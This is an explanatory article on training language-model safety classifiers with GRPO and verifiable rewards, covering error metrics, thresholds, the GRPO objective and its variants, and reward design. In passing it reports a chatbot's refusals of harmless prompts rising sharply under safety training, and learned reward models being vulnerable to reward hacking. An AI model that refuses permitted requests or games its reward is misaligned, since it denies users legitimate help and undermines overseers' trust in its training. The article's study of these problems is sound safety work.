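# Training Language-Model Safety Classifiers with GRPO and Verifiable Rewards

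## What is a language-model safety classifier, and how are its errors measured?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content safe or unsafe under a given set of rules. The content may be a user's message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a social network post. Developers also call these models guard models or guardrails, and many now build them from large language models, which can read the rules along with the content. Since 2025, some developers have trained them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same input and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. A classifier can fail by flagging harmless content or by missing harmful content, and much of the case for or against GRPO depends on how one counts those failures.

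### The task

A safety classifier judges whether the prompts sent to a separate main model, or that model's replies, are safe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm made with Nvidia, describes the usual arrangement, in which an input check screens the prompt before it reaches the main model and an output check screens the reply before the user sees it. The input check can stop a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) and save the cost of running the main model. The output check can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt. Some products use only one check, and a single classifier can judge both prompt and reply in one call.

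*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function that takes the user's prompt and the main model's reply and returns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. *RSafe* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to the same problem, also treats the guard as separate from the model it guards. On a social network, there may be no chatbot to guard. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers at Meta whose input combines an instruction, a written policy and the content under review, which can include an account's name, biography, follower count and recent posts. The classifier estimates the probability that the content violates the policy.

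The written policy defines what counts as a violation. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests prohibits subjects such as weapons and fraud, but exempts mentions of them for education, news, fiction or prevention. Under this policy, a request for pipe-bomb instructions is a violation, but a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history is not. Keyword filters handle this distinction badly, which is a major reason to use a language model.

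Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set the pattern that most later classifiers follow. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, and put the list of prohibited categories in the model's input. To train the model to apply the list it was given, they removed the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

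### A different use of the same method

Researchers also use GRPO to train the answering model itself to refuse harmful requests. Readers often confuse this with training a classifier, because both involve safety and rewards that a program can check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, reward a chatbot for safe replies and measure how often it still gives harmful ones and how often it refuses harmless requests. In one of their tests, ordinary GRPO cut an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful replies on the HarmBench benchmark from 52.3 to 18.8 percent, but its refusals of harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark rose from 0.4 to 25.6 percent.

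*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the answering model. Its "verifiable rewards" for safety are scores from another language model, which grades each reply on criteria such as harmlessness and consistency with the reasoning before it. A safety classifier outputs one of a few fixed labels, so a program can compare its verdict directly with a gold label, the label that the developers treat as correct. Over-refusal in a chatbot resembles a false alarm in a classifier, but their rates describe different systems, and an improvement in one is not evidence of an improvement in the other.

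### One token or a rationale

Safety classifiers give their verdicts in two main forms. A one-token classifier gives its verdict in the first token it produces (a token is a word or piece of a word). Llama Guard, for example, first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. A reasoning classifier first writes a rationale that works through the written policy step by step, then gives its verdict. The same model can do both. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares a mode in which the model labels the content and then explains the label with a mode in which the explanation comes first, which is the only order that lets the explanation affect the verdict.

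The standard way to train either form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to give high probability to target outputs that the developers supply. Its loss function is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For a one-token classifier with input x (instruction, written policy and content) and gold label y, this is

loss = −log P(y | x)

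If the gold label is "unsafe" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the model gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and training adjusts the model's weights much more strongly. For a reasoning classifier the target also includes a rationale r. Liu, Gao and colleagues minimise

loss = −log P(r, y | x) = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The loss term for the rationale sums over all its tokens, often a hundred or more, while the verdict takes up only one or a few. Most of the training signal therefore concerns the wording of the rationale, and a model can lower its loss by imitating the supplied rationale more closely without getting more verdicts right.

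Liu, Gao and colleagues obtained their rationales by giving GPT-4o the prompt, the reply and the gold labels and asking it to write the reasoning in between. This produced about 460,000 reasoning steps for 127,000 examples. These rationales have a weakness, because GPT-4o wrote them with the correct labels in its input, whereas the classifier has to work out the labels itself.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested what such rationales add. Na trained two copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass through this corpus, one on rationales and labels and the other on labels alone. The average F1 score, a summary of both kinds of error defined below, was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. T5, a smaller model with a different design, scored 72.97 with rationales and 80.02 without. These results suggest that SFT on another model's rationales does not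 by itself make a better classifier. They do not show whether a model gains more when it writes its own rationales and training rewards those that reach the right verdict.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. It catches 90 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags 198 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
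| Safe messages | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is safe content that the classifier flags, and a miss is unsafe content that it passes. The standard measures, which Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out for classifiers in general, come straight from these counts:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 90 / 100 = 90 percent.
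- Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe: 90 / 288 = 31 percent.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.46.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An ordinary average of 31 and 90 percent would be about 61 percent, which would hide that more than two in three flags are wrong. Accuracy is even more misleading, because this classifier labels 97.9 percent of the messages correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99 percent.

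### Why rare violations make precision hard

The classifier in the example flags only 2 percent of safe messages, which sounds like a low error rate. Its precision is poor because safe messages outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so that 2 percent of the large group outweighs 90 percent of the small one. If π is the share of content that is unsafe, R the recall and f the share of safe content flagged (the false-positive rate), then

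precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

With recall held at 90 percent and the false-positive rate at 2 percent, the same classifier would get very different marks on different data:

| Share of content that is unsafe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 4 percent | 0.08 |
| 1 percent (the example) | 31 percent | 0.46 |
| 7 percent | 77 percent | 0.83 |
| 44 percent | 97 percent | 0.94 |

The last two rows match real benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis, roughly 7 percent of the prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot, are toxic, while XSTest consists of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A classifier can achieve a high F1 on a test set that is nearly half unsafe and still raise many false alarms on live traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this problem with the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a positive test result without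 considering how common the condition is.

The rarity of harmful content also makes recall hard to measure. A reviewer can estimate precision by checking only what the classifier flagged, but estimating recall requires searching the unflagged content for misses, and a random sample contains few of them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, estimated both for the default moderation system of the social network Bluesky, which combines automated labelling with human review. They agreed with the system on 83.7 percent of 1,000 posts that it had labelled. Among 1,000 random posts, they judged 4.5 times as many harmful as the system had labelled, which puts its recall at 0.222.

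### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers can give a score as well as a verdict. Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first token is "unsafe". For models that reason, *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) lets the model finish its rationale, adds the opening of the verdict line, and reads off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. The operator then chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of a violation only if the classifier is well calibrated.

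Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses. The 10,000 messages might come out as follows, with invented counts for every threshold except 0.5:

| Threshold | Unsafe caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97 | 900 | 97% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 198 | 90% | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 50 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 5 | 45% | 90% | 0.60 |

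The model is the same in every row, and the best row depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat product may tolerate some misses to avoid flagging harmless users, and that a clinical or child-safety tool should accept more false alarms. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) describes the usual procedure as estimating the probability first and then searching for the threshold that suits the chosen measure. If the probabilities are accurate, the right threshold is 0.5 when both errors are equally bad and 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

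The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it, PRAUC, summarises the curve in one number, with 1 for a perfect classifier. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that a classifier guessing at random gets an area equal to the share of unsafe items, so the baseline depends on the dataset. Inan and colleagues report an area of 0.945 for Llama Guard on prompts from their own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. About 48 percent of the prompts in their dataset were unsafe, against roughly 7 percent in ToxicChat, so part of the drop would appear even if the classifier separated safe from unsafe prompts equally well on both.

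Operators who can tolerate few false alarms often care about one strict point on the curve, such as R@P90, the recall when the threshold is set so that precision is 90 percent. In the table, R@P90 is 45 percent. At that threshold, the classifier flags only 5 of 9,900 safe messages, a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent.

### Moving along the curve and raising it

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 in the table nearly doubles precision, lowers recall by 15 points, and raises F1 from 0.46 to 0.67. This moves the operator along the precision-recall curve without retraining the model. A better classifier has a higher curve. For example, it might catch the same 90 unsafe messages with 60 false alarms instead of 198, and still catch 72 when precision has to be 90 percent, results the original model could not achieve at any threshold.

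Many comparisons of safety classifiers report only the F1 of the final verdicts, which reflects a single point on each model's precision-recall curve. If a new training method raises F1, the model may have become better at distinguishing safe from unsafe content, or it may only be flagging less often. Comparing precision at equal recall, or comparing the full curves, would show which happened.

Even the curves may not show which classifier is better overall, because they can cross. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for safety classification and ran it with and without a rationale. Reasoning made it more accurate at the default threshold. When they raised the threshold until at most 1 percent of safe items crossed it, average recall over nine test sets was 13.8 percent with reasoning and 40.0 percent without. Na compared two different kinds of model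 at the same false-positive rate and found recall of 10.1 percent for a reasoning classifier and 44.8 percent for a small label-only one.

The area under the curve can miss such a weakness. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, a model had a PRAUC of 0.77, which did not look alarming, but its R@P90 was 0.05, so an operator who needed 90 percent precision would have caught one violation in twenty. Liu, Lu and colleagues changed only how they obtained the score, by having the model answer some narrower questions and then give its label again. PRAUC rose to 0.89 and R@P90 to 0.59.

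## How does GRPO train a model on answers that can be checked?

Reinforcement learning has a model write its own outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can therefore train a reasoning classifier with gold labels, without the written rationales that supervised fine-tuning would give it to imitate. GRPO is a comparatively simple form of reinforcement learning because it needs no second model to estimate how well the first one should do.

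### Policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model in training and has no connection with the written policy that a safety classifier applies. Let P_θ(o | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to output o on input x, and let R(o) be the reward for that output. The aim is to raise the average reward

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(o | x) R(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. A check such as "does the verdict match the gold label?" gives a yes or a no, so the training program cannot calculate how a small change in the weights would change R. It can calculate how the change would affect the probabilities, and that is enough. A rule of calculus, ∇P = P ∇log P, turns the slope of J into an average over outputs that the model itself samples:

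∇J(θ) = average of R(o) ∇log P_θ(o | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. SFT moves the weights along ∇log P for a target that the developers supply. The policy gradient uses the model's own output as the target and scales the step by the reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this amounts to fine-tuning only on the outputs that were right.

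Estimates of this average from a few samples are noisy. Suppose two equally likely outputs earn rewards of 10 and 11. Each gets a large upward push whenever the model samples it, and the better one gains only through the small difference between the pushes. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 leaves +0.5 and −0.5, so the better output becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. The subtraction does not bias the estimate as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log P is zero and the baseline term drops out. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

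The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single advantage applies to every token in the rationale and the verdict. The advantage doesn't identify which sentence led to the right answer. Useful sentences become more likely only because they appear more often in right outputs than in wrong ones, and that difference shows only over many samples.

### From PPO's value model to a group average

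Before GRPO, developers commonly trained language models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) so that a model could be updated several times on each batch of samples. With the plain policy gradient, reusing a batch often changes the model so much that its performance collapses. PPO limits how much an update can improve the training objective by raising or lowering the probability of a sampled action, which for a language model is a token. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training without any limit averaged −0.39 and PPO averaged 0.82.

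PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect given the output so far. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, raises two objections to using a value model. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward normally arrives only at the last one.

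GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the value model. If six of eight verdicts are right, the baseline is 0.75, which directly estimates how well the model does on that input. This method requires more sampling, and Shao and colleagues drew 64 outputs for each question. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH benchmark.

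Those rewards came from a reward model, another network that estimates how good an answer is. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced it with a program that checks the answer, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 and any other answer 0. They trained with PPO, but the term RLVR applies whatever the training algorithm. Training on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following raised their 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. Its average on six safety benchmarks, which the reward did not cover, fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

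*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined GRPO with verifiable rewards on a large scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model without SFT beforehand. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it checked its own work more. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

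R1-Zero showed that a check on the final answer can be enough to train long and effective reasoning, without worked examples to copy. The training may not have created this ability from nothing, since Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the V3 base model on mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its steps. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the full R1 model DeepSeek added SFT and a reward for keeping to one language.

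### One training step

The example below shows a GRPO step on a post that has the gold label "unsafe" and that a reasoning classifier usually, but not always, judges correctly.

1. The model writes G rollouts for the same input, choosing its tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the rollouts differ. Here G is 8.
2. A program compares each verdict with the gold label. Six rollouts end in "unsafe" and get a reward of 1. Two end in "safe" and get 0.
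3. The program subtracts the group mean, 6/8 = 0.75. This leaves +0.25 for each correct rollout and −0.75 for each wrong one.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. The advantages are now +0.577 for each correct rollout and −1.732 for each wrong one.
5. It changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong rollouts less likely, with a clipped probability ratio to limit the change.
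6. If the developers want it, a KL penalty pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Six times 0.577 is 3.46, and so is two times 1.732. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by 8, the number of rollouts. Code that divides by 7, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, would get +0.540 and −1.620.)

The full objective, in the form Shao and colleagues give, is

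J(θ) = average of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

The average runs over inputs and over the groups that the model samples for them. Training changes the weights to make J larger.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | number of rollouts in the group |
| oᵢ, \|oᵢ\| | the i-th rollout, and its length in tokens |
| t | position of a token in the rollout |
| Aᵢ | advantage of rollout i: (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation |
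| θ, θ_old | current weights, and the weights that produced the rollouts |
| ρᵢₜ | probability of token t under θ, divided by its probability under θ_old |
| ε | clip range, often 0.2 |
| Dᵢₜ | estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model at token t |
| β | strength of the KL penalty |

The ratio ρ starts at 1 for every token, because θ and θ_old are initially the same, and moves away from 1 as the program makes further updates from the same rollouts. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled it. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops growing once that probability passes 0.60. For a token in a wrong rollout with the same starting probability, the objective stops growing once the probability falls below 0.40. The "min" makes the limit one-sided, so if an update mistakenly lowers the token from the correct rollout to 0.30, raising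 it still increases the objective even though the ratio is outside the range.

The effect of clipping depends on the training set-up. Shao and colleagues made only one update from each batch of rollouts, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts and made an update from each. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of the full R1 model, DeepSeek set ε to 10. The lower limit was then −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, and a token could become eleven times as likely before the upper limit took effect.

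The KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from the start of training. For each token GRPO estimates the divergence as

D = P_ref / P_θ − log(P_ref / P_θ) − 1

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token 0.50 and the current model 0.25, D is 0.31. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, and DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero.

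Some developers leave the penalty out, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model takes up. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty mainly protects a learned reward model, which becomes unreliable when outputs stop resembling those it was trained on, whereas a rule-based check stays accurate however the trained model changes. But a check on the trained task does not protect the model's other abilities, and some evidence favors keeping the penalty. In the Tulu 3 experiments, which used automatic checks, models that moved further from their starting point typically had lower average scores across all benchmarks, even where the reward had gone up.

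### How the split in a group sets the weights

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on the share of rollouts that are correct. Call this share p. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

A(correct) = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

A(wrong) = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these formulas and points out that the advantages depend on how difficult the input is for the model. If the model usually gets an input right, each wrong rollout gets a large negative advantage and each correct one a small positive advantage. If it usually gets the input wrong, each correct rollout gets a large positive advantage.

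The total weight of an input is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its rollouts that are correct, so it is largest when half the rollouts are correct. The correct rollouts contribute p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)), and the wrong ones contribute (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)), which is the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | √(p(1 − p)) |
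|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this result for groups of any size. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the update for one input is

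√(p(1 − p)) × (average ∇log P of the correct rollouts − average ∇log P of the wrong ones)

The difference in brackets sets the direction, towards whatever distinguishes the correct rollouts from the wrong ones. The standard deviation sets the size.

The division also removes the scale of the rewards. A reward of 10 for a correct answer, as in Tulu 3, or rewards of +1 for right and −1 for wrong, give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A developer therefore cannot make misses count for more just by raising the reward on unsafe examples.

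### Unanimous groups

When the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The input then has no effect on the weights, except through any KL penalty, even though generating its rollouts took just as much computation. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing zero by zero.

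If the model gets an input right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 8, this is under 1 percent at p = 0.5 and 66 percent at p = 0.95. For groups of 16, the chance at p = 0.95 falls to 44 percent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a model's recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems and found that 44 percent of groups of 8 would be unanimous. Safety verdicts have only two values, and a competent classifier gets many inputs right almost every time, so unanimous groups are likely to be common in classifier training too.

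Groups whose answers are all right waste computation, but the model has little left to learn from them. Groups whose answers are all wrong are more of a problem, because the model gets no correction on inputs where it needs it. SFT does correct the model on these inputs. If a one-token classifier gives the gold label a probability of 1 percent, the SFT loss is 4.61 and the push towards the label is strong. With GRPO, a group of 8 rollouts on that input would include a correct one only 8 percent of the time.

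Larger groups help with hard inputs but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculated how many rollouts it takes for the average update to reach 95 percent of its size in a very large group. An input that the model gets right half the time needs 11 rollouts, and one that it gets right 5 percent of the time needs 69. With 8 rollouts, the average update for the harder input is about half its full size.

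Mroueh worked out where repeated GRPO training leads under idealised conditions, in which each round finds the best possible model for its objective and there is no clipping. If p_ref is the reference model's success rate on an input and p the rate after the last round, the next round gives

p_new / (1 − p_new) = p_ref / (1 − p_ref) × exp( 1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + c)) )

where c is the small constant in the denominator. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate ends up above that of the reference model. If the reference model never succeeds, the right-hand side is zero and stays there, as one would expect from the unanimously wrong groups. With β at 0.04, the exponential is around e⁵⁰ or more, and the success rate goes to practically 100 percent on any input where the reference model had a realistic chance. Real training takes small steps and shares one set of weights across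 all inputs, so it stops well short of this. The direction is the same, though, and it holds even for inputs whose label is open to dispute, which is a reason to be wary of the trained classifier's confidence scores.

### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

Researchers have proposed many changes to GRPO. One of them, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the divisions by the standard deviation and by rollout length.

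The length division spreads each rollout's advantage over its tokens. A wrong rollout with an advantage of −1.732 gets a push of −0.035 per token if it is 50 tokens long and −0.0035 if it is 500 tokens long. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for wrong answers by making them longer. Among correct answers, short ones get the stronger push per token. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO continued to lengthen responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy on the benchmarks. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that this bias may explain part of the growth in reasoning length in models such as R1-Zero. The same bias can affect a classifier that writes rationales of varying length, but not one that outputs a single token.

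The argument about dividing by the standard deviation is less clear-cut. The division gives more weight to inputs that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Evenly split groups still get the most total weight. A group of 8 that splits 7 to 1 gets 66 percent as much as an even split with the division, and 44 percent without it, when total weight is proportional to p(1 − p). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes nearly decided groups as getting the most weight and contested ones as getting hardly any. That is true of single rollouts, since the one wrong answer in a group of 8 has an advantage of −2.65, but not of whole inputs.

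The division changes the goal of training. Bay and Yearick explain that, in large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO's goal, going from 98 to 99 percent or from 1 to 2 percent counts about four times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest inputs, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Developers therefore have a reason to remove the division if they want the highest average accuracy, and to keep it if they care about rare and difficult cases.

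### DAPO: replacing unanimous groups

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO). *DAPO* (2025) reports that in a first attempt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, well below the 47 percent that DeepSeek had reported for a model of that size. Two of the changes that closed the gap relate directly to the problems above.

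The first is dynamic sampling, which discards every group that is all right or all wrong and samples more inputs until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps the number of useful inputs constant as the model improves and more of its groups become unanimous. It requires more rollouts per update, but in the DAPO experiments the model reached the same accuracy sooner. Dynamic sampling doesn't help with inputs that the model always gets wrong, because it discards them along with the easy ones.

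DAPO also raises the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Training therefore favors tokens that are already likely, and in the team's early runs the rollouts in some groups became almost identical, which left GRPO little to compare. Raising the upper limit slowed this loss of variety. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

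DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that long rollouts count in proportion to their length, and phases in a penalty for outputs that approach the maximum length. It drops the KL penalty as well. The team added the changes one after another. Dynamic sampling came last and brought the largest gain, raising the score from 42 percent to the final 50 percent. The wider clip added 2 points. These figures come from one model and one order of addition, and a different order might have changed how much each addition contributed.

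### GSPO: one ratio for the whole rollout

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) changes GRPO's probability ratio, which is meant to correct for the rollouts coming from slightly older weights. Such a correction works as an average over many samples, but GRPO applies it to each token using only the single token sampled at that position. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this adds noise, which builds up over long outputs. They developed GSPO for Alibaba's Qwen models after GRPO runs had collapsed beyond recovery.

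GSPO replaces the token ratios with one number for the rollout, the geometric mean of the ratios of its tokens:

s = (P_θ(o | x) / P_θ_old(o | x))^(1/|o|)

GSPO then clips whole rollouts instead of tokens. Suppose a correct rollout has 100 tokens, and an update has multiplied the probability of one token by 1.5 and left the others unchanged. GRPO would clip that token and use the other 99. In GSPO, s is 1.5^(1/100), or about 1.004. This exceeds the upper limit of 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues set, so the whole rollout drops out of the update. In their experiments, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

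GSPO helped most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10 percent of the experts that handled a given rollout changed after each update, which made the token ratios swing widely. GRPO trained this model properly only when the program stored and reused the old choice of experts, a workaround that GSPO did not need.

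The explanation for GSPO's success is in some doubt. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test, on the same kind of model, that removed the ratio from the update and kept only the clipping of whole rollouts. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the version that kept the ratio, which suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping. For safety classifiers, output length matters more than this dispute. If a rollout is a single token, s equals the ordinary token ratio and GSPO differs from GRPO only in its clip range. The two methods differ more as the rationale gets longer.

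The main differences are these:

| | Divides by standard deviation | Treatment of length | Probability ratio | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | averages within each rollout | per token, equal limits | stay in the batch, no effect |
| Dr. GRPO | no | divides by a constant | per token, equal limits | stay in the batch, no effect |
| DAPO | yes | averages over all tokens in the group | per token, wider upper limit | replaced by mixed groups |
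| GSPO | yes | averages within each rollout | one per rollout, very narrow limits | stay in the batch, no effect |

### What researchers use in late 2026

All three variants remain in use, and none has replaced the original. In July 2026, Bay and Yearick called GRPO the workhorse of training with verifiable rewards. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) builds on DAPO's dynamic sampling and gives more weight to difficult inputs. *ACLArena* (September 2026) uses GSPO to train agents that learn a series of tasks, and *Glasseek* (October 2026) uses it as the starting point for a search agent. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's answers keep getting longer but not more accurate.

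After GSPO, the Qwen team also introduced SAPO in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025). *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAPO as another way to handle noisy token ratios and links it to the training of the Qwen3-VL models. Most of this evidence comes from research papers on mathematics and agents, so it is only a rough guide to what large AI companies use internally or what works best for a classifier with two possible verdicts.

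## How is a safety verdict turned into a reward, and what does the training pipeline look like?

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every rollout. For a safety classifier, developers usually start by comparing the verdict with the gold label, and they often add terms for the category, the format or the rationale. The comparison takes a few lines of code, and most of the effort goes into obtaining good labels, giving the model a reasonable starting point, and choosing examples it can still learn from.

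### What a program can verify

A safety reward is verifiable only in the sense that a program can compare the verdict in a rollout with the stored gold label and return the same reward each time it scores that rollout. The program cannot check whether the gold label is right or whether the rationale supports the verdict.

The gold label on a borderline post records someone's judgment of how a written policy applies, so if two trained reviewers disagree, no calculation can settle it. In mathematics, the stored answer follows from the question, and anyone can recompute that 17 × 24 is 408. In coding, a unit test checks the code's behavior directly by running it on set inputs and checking the output. These checks also produce errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that in coding tasks some wrong solutions earn a reward and some correct ones earn nothing. But a developer can repair a weak test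 by adding cases.

The steps of the rationale are even harder to check. In their study of moderation at Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues point out that there is no "safety compiler" to audit a model's reasoning the way a compiler checks code. If a rationale misreads the post but reaches the right label by luck, the rollout still gets the full accuracy reward.

A wrong gold label reverses the training signal without changing its size. If a reviewer had mislabelled the unsafe post in the earlier example as safe, the six correct rollouts would each get an advantage of −0.58 instead of +0.58, and the two wrong ones would each get +1.73 instead of −1.73.

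### Scoring four outputs

Alibaba tested a simple reward for *YuFeng-XGuard*, although it trained the released model with SFT alone. The reward adds up three parts:

- +0.5 if the safety status (safe or unsafe) matches the gold label
- +0.5 if the category matches
- −0.2 if the format is wrong

Suppose a user asks where to buy an unregistered handgun, and the gold label is "unsafe" with the category "Dangerous Weapons". Four sampled outputs might score as follows, with advantages calculated as in ordinary GRPO:

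| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, Dangerous Weapons | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | +1.45 |
| Unsafe, Violent Terrorist Activities | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Safe | 0 | −0.70 |
| A long discussion with no readable label | −0.2 | −1.13 |

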